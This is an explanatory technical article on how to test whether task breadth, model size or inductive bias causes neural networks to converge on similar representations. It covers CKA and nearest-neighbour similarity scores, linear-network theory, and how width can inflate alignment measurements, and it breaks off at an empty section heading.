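# How to test whether task breadth, model size or inductive bias makes neural networks converge on similar representations

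## The three proposed causes and why they are hard to separate

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through successive layers of simple units. Training adjusts the connections between the units, called weights, until the outputs are close to the ones the trainer wants. The network's representation of the input at any one layer is a vector, a list of numbers giving how active each unit is. Training produces these representations without anyone designing them.

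Two networks that start from different random weights, or learn from different data, represent the same input with lists of numbers that look nothing alike. But the relations among inputs often match. If one network gives "dog" and "cat" similar vectors, the other probably does too. Researchers have measured this resemblance since the mid-2010s, according to Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), and a few early studies found it was stronger among more powerful models. In 2024, four researchers then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed three causes: training on more tasks, larger networks, and a built-in preference for simple solutions. These causes are hard to separate because the networks people use have gained in all three respects together.

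### Comparing two representations

Unit 7 in one network has no particular relation to unit 7 in another, and the networks may have different numbers of units. Researchers therefore compare how each network relates inputs to one another, an approach Ilia Sucholutsky of New York University described to Quanta Magazine as "the similarity of similarities".

The first step is the kernel, a table with one row and one column per input. If $f(x_i)$ is the representation of input $x_i$, the entry for inputs $i$ and $j$ is the inner product of their vectors, found by multiplying matching entries and adding up:

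$$K_{ij} = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j) \rangle$$

With $m$ inputs, the kernel is an $m$ by $m$ table regardless of the network's width, so any two networks' kernels can be compared. The comparison needs a score for how well the kernels match, and most papers in this literature use one of two.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) comes from Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Subtract from each unit its average activation over the inputs, compute the kernels $\bar K$ and $\bar L$ of the two networks from these centered activations, and take the cosine of the angle between the two tables:

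$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \bar K_{ij}\,\bar L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \bar K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \bar L_{ij}^2}}$$

The mutual nearest-neighbour score uses less information. For each input $i$, list its $k$ closest inputs in network A, written $N_k^A(i)$, and its $k$ closest in network B, and count how many names appear on both lists:

$$s = \frac{1}{mk}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left| N_k^A(i) \cap N_k^B(i) \right|$$

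Both scores have a maximum of 1. A toy case shows how they differ. Suppose two networks have a single unit each, and four words produce these activations, already centered:

| Word | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| wolf | −4 | −1 |
| dog | −2 | −2 |
| cat | −1 | −4 |
| jellyfish | 7 | 7 |

Network A places the dog next to the cat, while network B places it next to the wolf. CKA is $61^2 / (70 \times 70)$, or about 0.76, and the jellyfish supplies 49 of the 61 in the numerator. The neighbour score with $k=1$ is only 0.5, because the networks agree on the nearest neighbour of "wolf" and of "cat" but disagree about "dog" and "jellyfish". With $k=2$ it rises to 0.875. Some agreement is expected by chance, since neighbour lists drawn at random would score $k/(m-1)$ on average, which here is a third for $k=1$ and two thirds for $k=2$.

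The scores also ignore different things. CKA stays the same if one network's vectors are all rotated or all scaled by a common factor, but it changes if they are stretched only in some directions. The neighbour score stays the same as long as each input's other inputs keep their order from nearest to farthest. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) settled on the neighbour score after CKA showed only a weak trend, and argued that the exact similarity of an orange to Bill Gates may not matter much. That argument is reasonable, but *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that the idealized hypothesis concerns agreement on all distances, while its main evidence concerns shared neighbours, a much weaker kind of agreement. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) found that network width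 and depth can also distort the scores.

### The hypothesis and the training objective

The platonic representation hypothesis holds that neural networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even different kinds of data, are coming to represent inputs in the same way. According to the hypothesis, they are converging on a statistical model of the world that produced the data.

The first of these claims could be true and the second false, since networks could grow more alike by picking up the same bad shortcut. The three proposed causes concern the first claim, convergence, which is the one that experiments on causes can test.

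Huh and colleagues derive the causes from the standard recipe for training a network. In simplified notation, training looks for

$$f^* = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}(f, x_i) \; + \; \mathcal{R}(f)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, which measures how badly the network does on training example $x_i$. The sum averages it over $n$ examples. $\mathcal{F}$ is the function class, the set of functions the network could compute with some setting of its weights. $\mathcal{R}$ is regularization, which favors some solutions over others that fit equally well. Part of it is explicit, such as a penalty on large weights, and part is implicit, a side effect of the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights).

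Each cause corresponds to one of these parts. The *multitask scaling hypothesis* concerns the averaged loss. Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for few, so a network trained on many tasks has fewer suitable representations to learn. The *capacity hypothesis* concerns $\mathcal{F}$. If a best representation exists, a larger function class is more likely to contain it, so large networks will tend to converge on it while small ones miss it in different ways. The *simplicity bias hypothesis* concerns $\mathcal{R}$. Deep networks favor simple fits to the data, and larger ones do so more strongly, which narrows the range of solutions they reach.

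The wording of each hypothesis makes it hard to vary one cause while holding the other two fixed. That would be the obvious test, since the three causes are clearly distinct on paper.

### What counts as a task

Huh and colleagues introduce the multitask hypothesis by saying that each data point and each objective "places an additional constraint on the model". Their project page also groups the two together as "task and data pressures". On this view, doubling an image classifier's training set from one million to two million photographs constrains it in the same sense as also training it to judge depth.

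Adding tasks and adding data are different experimental treatments, but they are hard to separate. Suppose every task comes with 10,000 examples. Going from one task to five also increases the data from 10,000 examples to 50,000, and either change could be what raises alignment. Holding the total at 10,000 leaves only 2,000 examples per task, and the network may then learn each task less well. An experimenter therefore can't change the number of tasks without also changing either the total data or the data per task. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, interprets the hypothesis as a claim about tasks in the ordinary sense, and argues from networks trained on geometry problems that task diversity matters beyond the quantity of data. The hypothesis as originally worded would also hold if data alone drove convergence.

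The counting argument also applies only when the longer list of tasks contains the shorter one. Let $S_t$ be the set of representations good enough for task $t$. A network trained on tasks 1 to $N$ has to learn a representation in the intersection of $S_1, \dots, S_N$, and adding a task can never enlarge that intersection. But five easy tasks may well allow more representations than one hard task that isn't among them.

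*Explanatory models in neuroscience* (Cao and Yamins, 2021) calls this idea the contravariance principle and frames it in terms of difficulty, where task A is harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. Sorting photographs into a thousand categories constrains a network far more than telling two plain shapes apart on a grey background. The paper acknowledges that the principle is a tautology, "all else equal". *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) adds that the original notions of task difficulty and solution-set size were not mathematically specific, which makes it hard to predict how much convergence a given set of tasks should produce.

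Two networks can each have fewer possible solutions without becoming more aligned. A small set can still contain solutions that are far apart. The networks may also learn different tasks. If one learns tasks 1 and 2 and another learns tasks 3 and 4, each has fewer solutions than before, but something else, such as a common structure behind all four tasks, has to make their solutions similar. Task breadth, the number and variety of tasks each network learns, therefore needs to be distinguished from task overlap, the number of tasks the two networks share. Raising breadth by drawing more tasks from a fixed pool usually raises overlap as well.

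### Sufficient data and a shared optimum

The capacity hypothesis depends on more than model size. Huh and colleagues also require that a globally optimal representation exists and that there is sufficient data, and each condition involves one of the other two causes.

Two networks can be large enough to reach the lowest possible loss, and reach it, yet still fail to align, because the loss depends only on a network's outputs and very different representations can give identical outputs. Kornblith and colleagues show this algebraically. Let $X$ hold a layer's activations and let the next layer compute $\sigma(XW + \beta)$, where $W$ and $\beta$ are its weights and offsets and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. Replacing $X$ by $XA$ and $W$ by $A^{-1}W$, for any invertible matrix $A$, leaves every output unchanged but can greatly change the distances between inputs at that layer, and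 therefore CKA.

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, analyze a simplified model built from linear layers. Most of the weight settings that reach the lowest loss in this model are not aligned. But stochastic gradient descent (the standard optimizer, which adjusts the weights using small random batches of data) finds solutions in which every pair of layers matches up to a rotation, even across networks of different width and depth. Linear models are much simpler than modern language models, but this result is hard to explain by capacity alone, because the networks converge through the optimizer's bias toward certain solutions among equally good ones, which falls under the third hypothesis.

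The data condition ties the capacity hypothesis to task breadth, because a larger network generally has more ways to fit a fixed dataset, and only more data or tasks can rule out the extra ones. Cao and Yamins observe in a footnote that shrinking a network also constrains it, and that their approach should therefore work best with networks just large enough for the task. This is in tension with the capacity hypothesis. Yamins and Nayebi likewise state the principle for a fixed architecture size, and prove their strongest results for minimal networks, which have no redundant units.

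The two views can both be right over different ranges of network size. While a network is too small for its task, making it bigger may let it reach a solution that other networks also reach. Once it is big enough, further growth allows networks to differ more, unless some bias limits those differences. Whether bigger networks align more then depends on how big they are relative to the difficulty of the tasks and the amount of data.

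### A bias that grows with the network

Part of the simplicity bias hypothesis is that the bias strengthens with model size, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Doubling a network's width enlarges $\mathcal{F}$ and, if the hypothesis is right, also changes the effective $\mathcal{R}$. A rise in alignment would then support the second and third hypotheses equally.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) provides independent support for the link between model size and inductive bias. It argues that adding parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) makes a network both more flexible and more inclined toward solutions that compress well. The proposed explanation is that flat solutions, where small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss, tend to be simple and make up a greater share of the possible solutions in larger networks. Training is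 then more likely to end in one.

The solution that simplicity bias favours also depends on the amount of data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) models learning as compression, which minimizes the combined length of two descriptions, one of the rule and one of whatever the rule fails to predict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crude shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits of error per example, while a subtler rule takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.1. The shortcut gives the shorter total below 2,250 examples, and the subtler rule gives the shorter total above that. An experiment that adds tasks, and data with them, can therefore change which solution is favoured even though the optimizer and the preference for short descriptions stay the same.

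An experimenter also cannot remove inductive bias entirely. Setting a weight penalty to zero removes one explicit term from $\mathcal{R}$, but training still requires an optimizer, and every optimizer is biased toward some solutions. An experimenter can therefore only compare one bias with another. The comparison also needs a stated measure of simplicity, because a solution with small weights does not necessarily have a short description.

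### Competence comes along with all three

Even if all the wording problems above were solved, each of the three causes would still be confounded with improvement in the network's performance.

Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare summarize the standard finding that loss on unseen text falls as a power law in model size (the number of parameters), and likewise in data and computing power. Training on more tasks can also improve performance. The *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a robot-control model fine-tuned on 5, then 10, then 19 manipulation tasks. Its average score on the same five tasks rose from 73.96% to 74.75% to 83.75%, so most of the gain came with the last nine tasks. Every task received six passes through its data, so the runs with more tasks also used more data and more training in total. Wilson attributes much of large networks' ability to handle new cases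 to their inductive bias, a preference for compressible solutions, combined with their flexibility.

High accuracy might also produce alignment by itself. Two networks that answer nearly every question correctly must agree on nearly every answer, and Huh and colleagues cite theoretical work according to which networks with similar outputs also have similar internal activations. They compare released models by plotting alignment against performance. All three hypotheses predict an upward slope on such a plot, but the slope would also appear if accuracy alone caused alignment, regardless of how the networks became accurate.

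## What theory predicts if only one cause is at work

To predict what each cause would do alone, it helps to start with a network simple enough to solve exactly. A two-layer linear network multiplies an input vector $x$ by a matrix $W_1$ to get its representation $h$, then multiplies $h$ by a second matrix $W_2$ to get its outputs $y$:

$$h = W_1 x, \qquad y = W_2 h$$

Each entry of $y$ is the answer to one task, and the number of entries in $h$ is the network's width. The network can compute only weighted sums of its inputs, so it is far weaker than the networks people use. But it has everything the three hypotheses involve: tasks, width, and many weight settings that fit the same data equally well.

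### Identical outputs from different representations

The substitution that Kornblith and colleagues used also works here. For any invertible matrix $T$ (one whose effect another matrix can undo), replacing $W_1$ by $TW_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2T^{-1}$ changes the representation from $h$ to $Th$ but leaves every output the same. Adding tasks doesn't prevent this, because each new task adds a row to $W_2$, and that row can be multiplied by $T^{-1}$ just like the existing rows.

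So the tasks determine which information $h$ must keep, and the width determines whether that information fits. In this network, only inductive bias makes training prefer one $T$ over another, so it determines how $h$ arranges the information, with some inputs close together and others far apart.

The effect on alignment scores can be large. Suppose the inputs are isotropic, which here means two uncorrelated entries with equal variance. Network A represents an input as $x$ itself. Network B stretches the second entry tenfold, so its representation is $\mathrm{diag}(1,10)\,x$. B can solve any task that A can, by dividing the second entry by ten on the way out. For isotropic inputs, linear CKA depends only on the matrix $P = W_1^\top W_1$ of each network:

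$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(P_A P_B)}{\|P_A\|\,\|P_B\|}$$

Here $\mathrm{tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries, and $\|P\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. $P_A$ is the identity matrix and $P_B$ is $\mathrm{diag}(1,100)$, so

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{1 + 100}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{10001}} \approx 0.71$$

If A also stretches its first entry tenfold, CKA drops to $200/10001$, or 0.02. The two networks still solve exactly the same tasks.

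Stretching can also change the neighbour score. The input $(0,1)$ is nearer to the origin than $(3,0)$, but network B moves it to $(0,10)$, which makes $(3,0)$ the nearer one. Milder stretches change the score less. Shi and colleagues proved that an input keeps its $k$ nearest neighbours if the squared distance to the $(k+1)$th neighbour, divided by the squared distance to the $k$th, is larger than the unevenness of the stretch. In data of moderate dimension, the squared distance typically grows by only a few percent from the 10th neighbour to the 11th, so for $k=10$ the guarantee covers only mild stretches.

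Canonical correlation analysis gives a different result for the same pair. It finds a weighted sum of A's units and a weighted sum of B's units that correlate as strongly as possible, then repeats this with sums uncorrelated with those already found. Invertible linear maps don't change the correlations, because the weights can undo them. For $x$ and $\mathrm{diag}(1,10)\,x$, every correlation is 1. An experimenter who changed the optimizer could therefore see no effect with canonical correlation but a large one with CKA.

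Both measures can also make wide networks look more similar than they are. If a network has at least as many units as there are test inputs, and its activation vectors for those inputs are linearly independent, some linear map turns its representation of them into any other. Two such networks get a perfect canonical correlation even if they have nothing in common. CKA can also be above zero for unrelated networks. Shi and colleagues calculate that randomly shuffling which input in one network is paired with which input in the other gives an average CKA of $\sqrt{d_A d_B}/(m-1)$, where $m$ is the number of inputs and $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the effective numbers of dimensions the representations occupy. With 1,001 inputs, two networks that each occupy 10 dimensions score 0.01 by chance, and two that each occupy 100 score 0.1. If wider networks spread their activity over more dimensions, uncorrected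 CKA will rise with width even when the networks have no more in common.

### What selects one representation

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every weight setting that minimizes squared error in a two-layer linear network. They assumed that the hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output layers, but made no assumptions about the training data or algorithm.

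The freedom is even greater than $T$ alone suggests. Some directions in the inputs may be irrelevant to every task, and a network can discard them, or keep them if its output layer cancels their effect. The three researchers demonstrated this with a task in which a network places items in a hierarchy. They found weights that produce correct outputs even though the hidden representations of the items trace the shape of an elephant. Because one network may keep irrelevant information that another discards, even canonical correlation can fall below 1 for two networks that compute the same function.

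Only some further requirements remove this freedom. Minimizing the entries of the product $W_2W_1$, which is the network's overall function, leaves the representation almost as arbitrary as before. Minimizing the total squared weights fixes the representation up to rotations and reflections, which CKA ignores. In the stretch example, if the task is to reproduce both inputs, the unstretched network has total squared weights of $2 + 2 = 4$. Stretching by $\mathrm{diag}(1,10)$ raises the total to $101 + 1.01$, or about 102, so even a small penalty on the weights rules out the stretched network.

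Braun and colleagues then asked what might push a network towards one of these constrained solutions. Their answers were:

| Requirement | Does it fix the representation's geometry? |
|---|---|
| Lowest error on the training data | No |
| Lowest error on a second, unseen dataset as well | No |
| Robustness to noise in the inputs | No |
| Robustness to noise in the weights | Yes |

The result for unseen data helps test whether competence alone produces alignment. If high accuracy were enough, the most accurate solutions should share a geometry, but in this network they don't. However, this result only shows which solutions exist, and ordinary training may never reach some of them.

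Nonlinear networks have less freedom to change their representations without changing their outputs, but they still have a lot. Braun and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on the handwritten digits in MNIST. They then altered the network until its hidden activations for 1,024 images together formed a picture of two elephants, without changing any predicted label in the training set. They also made changes that preserve the outputs exactly, such as duplicating a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies. When they added noise to the weights, networks altered by rescaling units, duplicating them or adding useless ones lost accuracy faster than the originals.

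In the linear theory, minimizing the total squared weights fixes one geometry, and robustness to weight noise fixes another. The two coincide when the inputs are isotropic, but in general they differ. This can be tested, because networks trained under the same bias should align closely with each other, and less closely with networks trained under the other bias. A preference for "simple" solutions would lead to convergence only if the networks shared the same notion of simplicity.

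### Whether more data can do the same work

*An Information-Geometric View of the Platonic Hypothesis* instead attributes convergence mainly to data. It treats learning as Bayesian inference, in which a prior assigns probabilities to the possible weight settings and each example updates them. As the dataset grows, the probability concentrates on the settings that best approximate the true distribution of the data. If the networks are expressive enough, they must then learn the same function, and the paper concludes that their representations align.

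The step from the same function to the same representation is the weak point. In the linear network, $(W_1, W_2)$ and $(TW_1, W_2T^{-1})$ assign exactly the same probability to every possible dataset. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{p(TW_1,\, W_2T^{-1} \mid \text{data})}{p(W_1,\, W_2 \mid \text{data})} = \frac{p(TW_1,\, W_2T^{-1})}{p(W_1,\, W_2)}$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the data, so more examples don't change the relative odds of the two representations. Those odds depend only on the prior, which is an inductive bias. The concentration argument may still hold for networks whose function determines their representation, but that is an extra assumption.

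Shi and colleagues tested this with linear autoencoders, which are two-layer linear networks trained to reproduce their inputs. They first used gradient descent with no regularizer and compared 48 pairs of independently trained networks at each of several dataset sizes. No pair agreed within the chosen tolerance on neighbour sets, distances or CKA at any size, and with unlimited data 0 of 500 pairs did. With weight decay, a penalty on squared weights, agreement was reliable from 4,096 examples upward. Starting from very small weights also gave reliable agreement. Every training procedure, including the unregularized one, gave reliable agreement from 4,096 examples upward about which directions in the data to keep, so the choice of procedure affected the geometry of the representations rather than the information they kept.

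The information-geometric paper also proves a "disunion theorem", under which networks that differ in how well they can approximate the data learn different representations, and the separation grows exponentially with the size of the dataset. If one network is too small for its task and another is large enough, more data should make the difference between them clearer. A plot of alignment against dataset size could easily hide this effect of capacity, because the same increase in data may bring two sufficiently large networks closer together.

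### Objectives that act on the representation itself

Everything so far assumes that the loss depends only on the network's outputs. Some training objectives depend directly on $h$, and these can determine its geometry without any further bias.

Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, analyze one such family. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns to give similar vectors to two views of the same thing, such as two captions of one scene. A second term in the objective prevents the network from giving every input the same vector. In the version they analyze most fully, this term whitens the representation, which means it forces the units to be uncorrelated and have equal variance. This rules out the stretched representation $\mathrm{diag}(1,10)\,x$ and leaves only the freedom to rotate or reflect.

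One theorem shows that networks trained separately on images and on text will learn the same representation up to a rotation if the pairs of views in both kinds of data connect the same states of the world. The proof assumes a finite set of world states, unlimited data, training that reaches the exact optimum, and a gap between the $k$th and $(k+1)$th largest eigenvalues of the matrix that describes the pairings, where $k$ is the width of the representation. When the pairings differ between images and text, a second theorem bounds the misalignment by the size of the difference divided by this gap.

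Their experiments suggest that the effect also holds outside the idealized setting. They trained text networks on captions from the web and measured the neighbour score against DINOv2, a widely used image network. The JEPA that saw two captions of the same scene reached 0.109 after 21.6 million training samples, while a network trained to predict the next token in the same captions needed 900 million to reach 0.111. Replacing a classifier's objective with a whitened one could therefore raise alignment sharply without adding any tasks, so an experiment on task breadth has to keep the type of objective fixed.

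### Tasks that span the world

The linear network shows that tasks determine which information a network must keep. Two networks with no tasks in common will therefore converge only if their different tasks require the same information. *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) gives conditions under which different tasks do require the same information.

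In this setting, the state of the world is a point $x^*$ in a $D$-dimensional space, called the latent space because the network never observes it directly. The network receives a series of noisy, distorted measurements of the point. Each task is a yes-or-no question about which side of a flat boundary the point lies on, and the network reports a probability for each answer.

Each correct probability also gives the point's distance from one boundary. It is close to one half when the point lies near the boundary and close to 0 or 1 when the point lies far away, because noise is then unlikely to have carried the measurements across. With enough boundaries, these distances determine the point's position. Suppose a two-dimensional world has boundaries at $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 0$, and the noise left after averaging the measurements has a standard deviation of 0.1. Probabilities of 0.84 and 0.16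 then place the estimate one standard deviation above the first boundary and one below the second, at $(0.1, -0.1)$. Another network could learn two slanted boundaries instead and recover the same point.

The theorem has three main conditions. First, there must be some noise, because without it every probability would be 0 or 1 and the distances would be lost. Second, the network must output the correct probabilities. Third, there must be at least $D$ tasks whose boundaries face in enough different directions to span the latent space. Under these conditions, the representation must contain an estimate of $x^*$. If the output units use a sigmoid or similar function, a linear readout can approximately recover this estimate. When the boundaries are random and far outnumber the dimensions, the directions encoding the different coordinates also become orthogonal.

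Because of the spanning condition, the diversity of tasks matters more than their number. A network that learned a hundred tasks that all test whether $x_1$ exceeds some threshold would not need to represent $x_2$. Adding one task about $x_2$ would do more to meet the condition than adding another hundred about $x_1$.

Vafidis and colleagues checked the prediction by training recurrent networks and transformers on different numbers of random tasks. They fitted a linear readout of $x^*$ on part of the latent space and tested it on an unseen part. Performance was poor with fewer tasks than dimensions and improved once the number of tasks reached $D$. For recurrent networks, the improvement was abrupt in low-dimensional worlds and more gradual in high-dimensional ones. Transformers performed almost perfectly with $D$ or more tasks.

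In their discussion, they name the diversity and comprehensiveness of tasks as the key factor behind convergence, which goes further than the theorem. Their experiments measure whether each network encodes the world but do not compare two networks' representations with each other. A network that represents $x^*$ and another that represents $\mathrm{diag}(1,10)\,x^*$ both satisfy the conclusion about linear readout. The theorem also applies to any system that answers the questions correctly, whether it learned them as separate tasks or became competent in some other way.

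The linear network makes it possible to put numbers on what spanning does and does not achieve. Let two networks of width $D$ learn separate sets of random linear tasks on $D$ isotropic inputs, and let each end up with the smallest possible squared weights. For large $D$, random matrix theory gives these expected scores:

| Tasks per network | Mean squared canonical correlation | CKA |
|---|---|---|
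| $D/10$ | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| $D$ | 1 | 0.72 |
| $10D$ | 1 | 0.97 |

With $D$ tasks, each network has to keep every direction, so canonical correlation is perfect. CKA is lower because a small random set of tasks emphasizes some directions more than others, and it approaches 1 as more tasks even out the emphasis. The CKA column also depends on both networks minimizing their weights. Without that shared bias, even ten thousand tasks per dimension would leave the geometry undetermined. In this model, task breadth alone can make networks keep the same information, but high CKA requires both breadth and a shared bias.

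### Hard tasks and networks with no room to spare

The contravariance principle, that harder tasks have fewer solutions, also predicts that tasks make networks converge. But it is about two networks that solve the same task, whereas the platonic hypothesis is about networks trained on different tasks. Yamins and Nayebi note this difference and expect a much higher minimum level of alignment when the task is the same.

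The theorems depend on nonlinearity. As an input varies, a ReLU's output bends where its activation crosses zero. An invertible linear map can stretch this bend or mix it with other units' outputs, but it cannot remove it. If two networks match up to a linear map at two successive layers, before and after the ReLUs act, their bends must fall in the same places. Individual units in one network must therefore correspond to individual units in the other, apart from rescaling. The argument covers only units whose activation crosses zero on the data and whose output the next layer uses.

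Suppose a network must use at least $m$ of a layer's $d$ units to solve the task to a given loss. The theorem guarantees that at least a fraction $m/d$ of the layer's units will match. If the task needs 300 units and the layer has 400, at least 75% of the layer's units match. If the layer has 1,200 units and the task is the same, the guarantee falls to 25%.

A weaker guarantee doesn't support the idea that wider networks align better, though alignment may not actually fall. Yamins and Nayebi argue that real networks are probably less wasteful than their parameter counts suggest, because larger language models keep improving and so seem to use their extra units. They propose measuring $m/d$ by pruning units or retraining with narrower layers. Until someone does, we can only guess how strong the guarantee is for a large network.

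Another theorem assumes only that networks match at the final layer and concludes that they match at earlier layers too. It requires every layer to be minimal, with no redundant units, and it can fail for a set of weights with zero volume. Weights chosen at random would almost surely avoid that set, but training does not choose weights at random, and the paper leaves open whether training tends to end there.

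Even a perfect match between units doesn't guarantee a high CKA. Multiplying one ReLU unit's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten doesn't change the network's output. But this is the same $\mathrm{diag}(1,10)$ stretch as before, and it gives a CKA of 0.71 for two uncorrelated units of equal variance. Duplicating units has a similar effect. The principle therefore predicts convergence most clearly for measures that don't change when units are rescaled or duplicated.

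The theory implies that an easy task may have so many solutions that networks differ widely whatever their width or optimizer. Researchers often prefer small, simplified tasks because they are easier to control, but a null result on such an easy task is weak evidence about harder ones.

### What width can change

In the linear network, adding width affects similarity only until the network has enough hidden units for its task. Suppose inputs are again two-dimensional and isotropic, network A has to output $2x_1$ and $x_2$, and network B has to output $x_1$ and $2x_2$. With one hidden unit, each network minimizes its error by keeping only the input with the larger coefficient, so A keeps $x_1$, B keeps $x_2$, and their CKA is 0. With two units, each can keep both inputs. If training also minimizes the squared weights, $P_A$ becomes $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ and $P_B$ becomes $\mathrm{diag}(1,2)$,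 which gives a CKA of $4/5$. Adding more units doesn't change this value, because the tasks still weight the inputs differently.

This rise followed by a plateau is what the capacity hypothesis predicts. But the rise depends on the tasks being different. If both networks had A's tasks, both would keep $x_1$ at width one, and their CKA would already be 1. Two small linear networks trained on the same task with squared error generally miss the optimum in the same way, whereas according to the hypothesis small models miss it in different ways. For that to happen, they need different objectives, different architectures, or a training process that gets stuck in different places, all of which are common in practice.

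The plateau helps to separate capacity from simplicity bias. If capacity is the only cause, alignment should stop rising once both networks can hold everything their tasks require. If it keeps rising with width after that point, something else must be responsible, and the obvious candidate is a simplicity bias that strengthens with size. Weakening that bias should then flatten the later part of the curve but leave the early rise mostly intact.

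Competence could also explain the early rise and plateau in similarity, since the loss stops falling once the network is wide enough. It is a less plausible explanation for an effect of the optimizer when outputs are held fixed, because performance is then the same by construction. At least in theory, this makes the optimizer test the cleanest of the tests below. Ziyin and Chuang's theorem on stochastic gradient descent gives one case in which an optimizer alone selects aligned solutions.

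| Cause acting alone | Change to make | Predicted result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task breadth | Give networks of one fixed width disjoint sets of tasks, and enlarge the sets | Canonical correlation becomes high once each set spans the latent space | Follows from the theorem of Vafidis and colleagues, who published the broader claim that diverse tasks drive convergence |
| Task breadth | Add tasks that cover only directions already covered | The networks keep the same information as before | Follows from the spanning condition |
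| Capacity | Widen the networks with tasks and data fixed | Alignment rises until the required information fits, then stops | Huh and colleagues published the rise; the plateau follows from the definitions |
| Simplicity bias | Change the optimizer or regularizer while the outputs stay the same | CKA changes; canonical correlation does not if the networks keep the same information | Published for linear networks by Braun and colleagues and Shi and colleagues |
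| Simplicity bias | Compare networks trained under two different biases | CKA is higher within each group than between the groups, unless the biases favour the same geometry | Follows from the formulas of Braun and colleagues |
| Simplicity bias | Widen the networks after weakening the bias | The effect of width shrinks | Follows from the hypothesis as Huh and colleagues worded it |

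## Comparisons of models that already exist

Most of the evidence for convergence comes from networks that companies and laboratories had already trained and released. Comparing these networks takes few resources and lets researchers study models too large for a university group to train repeatedly under different conditions. However, the researchers cannot control how the models differ.

### The two original comparisons

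Huh and colleagues made two comparisons of this kind. One covered 78 vision models with various architectures, training objectives and datasets. The researchers ran every model on photographs of scenes from Places-365 and computed neighbour scores between models. They also measured how well each model's representation transferred to the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, a set of varied image tasks. They then grouped the models by average transfer performance and averaged the alignment within each group. Models in the groups that transferred better were more aligned with one another.

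The other comparison was between language models and vision models. These take different inputs, so the researchers used images from Wikipedia and their captions. The vision model's kernel measures how similar the images are to one another, the language model's kernel does the same for the captions, and the neighbour score compares the two kernels. The researchers measured each language model's ability by how few bits it needs to encode each byte of web text. Alignment with vision models increased roughly linearly with this ability, and better vision models also aligned more with language models.

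The highest score was about 0.16, which means that an image and its caption shared an average of 1.6 of their ten neighbours. In a set of 1,024 pairs, chance alone would give 0.1 shared neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 counts as strong alignment.

Neither comparison varied one cause at a time:

| What differed between weaker and stronger models | What it could be evidence for |
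|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Capacity, or a simplicity bias that grows with size |
| Amount and kind of training data | Task breadth, as Huh and colleagues worded it |
| Training objective | Task breadth, or a direct effect of the objective on geometry |
| Architecture and optimizer settings | Inductive bias |
| Performance | Competence alone |
| Width, and number of layers compared | Nothing about the networks, if the score itself depends on them |

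Sorting models by performance can also group them by training data and objective. This would happen if most of the top group were large networks trained on web photographs with similar objectives. The 78 models also included at least one with random weights, so the contrast between the groups may partly reflect the difference between trained and untrained networks.

### How width inflates CKA

The last row of the table concerns measurement and can be settled without training any models. Gröger and colleagues found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that width distorts similarity measurements, and this distortion can be large.

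Suppose two "networks" produce pure noise. For each of $n$ inputs, each network draws $d$ independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1. The inner product of an input's vector with itself is about $d$ in both networks, so the $n$ diagonal entries of the two kernels add about $nd^2$ to the numerator of CKA. The other entries have random signs and cancel out in the numerator. In the denominator they don't cancel, because CKA squares them first. There are about $n^2$ of them, each with a squared size of about $d$, which adds $n^2d$. Ignoring the small effect of centering,

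$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{nd^2}{nd^2 + n^2d} = \frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 1,024 inputs, two networks whose representations are unrelated noise have a CKA of about 0.2 at width 256 and about 0.8 at width 4,096. These scores are above zero because CKA counts each input's similarity to itself as agreement between the networks. The neighbour score leaves each input out of its own list of neighbours, and for the same noise it is about 0.01 at either width with $k=10$.

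When the widths differ, the chance score is the geometric mean of the two values of $d/(n+d)$. For example, with 1,024 inputs and a vision model of width 1,024, the chance score is 0.5 for a language model of width 1,024 and 0.67 for one of width 8,192. A plot of CKA against language model size would therefore slope upward even if the representations did not converge. The effect is smaller in real activations, because a few directions usually carry most of their variance. But it is still far from negligible, because the ratio of width to inputs ranges from 0.19 to 8 in the models that Huh and colleagues compared.

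Real similarity doesn't protect against the inflation. Gröger and colleagues analyzed pairs of networks that have part of their signal in common, and proved that with a fixed number of inputs, CKA approaches 1 as width grows, whatever the true value is. The noise calculation extends to this case. If $c$ is the CKA that unlimited inputs would give, the measured value is about

$$\frac{d + nc}{d + n}$$

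With 1,024 inputs and a true CKA of 0.25, the estimated CKA is 0.40 at width 256 and 0.85 at width 4,096. A researcher who trusted these estimates would wrongly report that alignment had more than doubled.

### How a search over layers inflates the maximum

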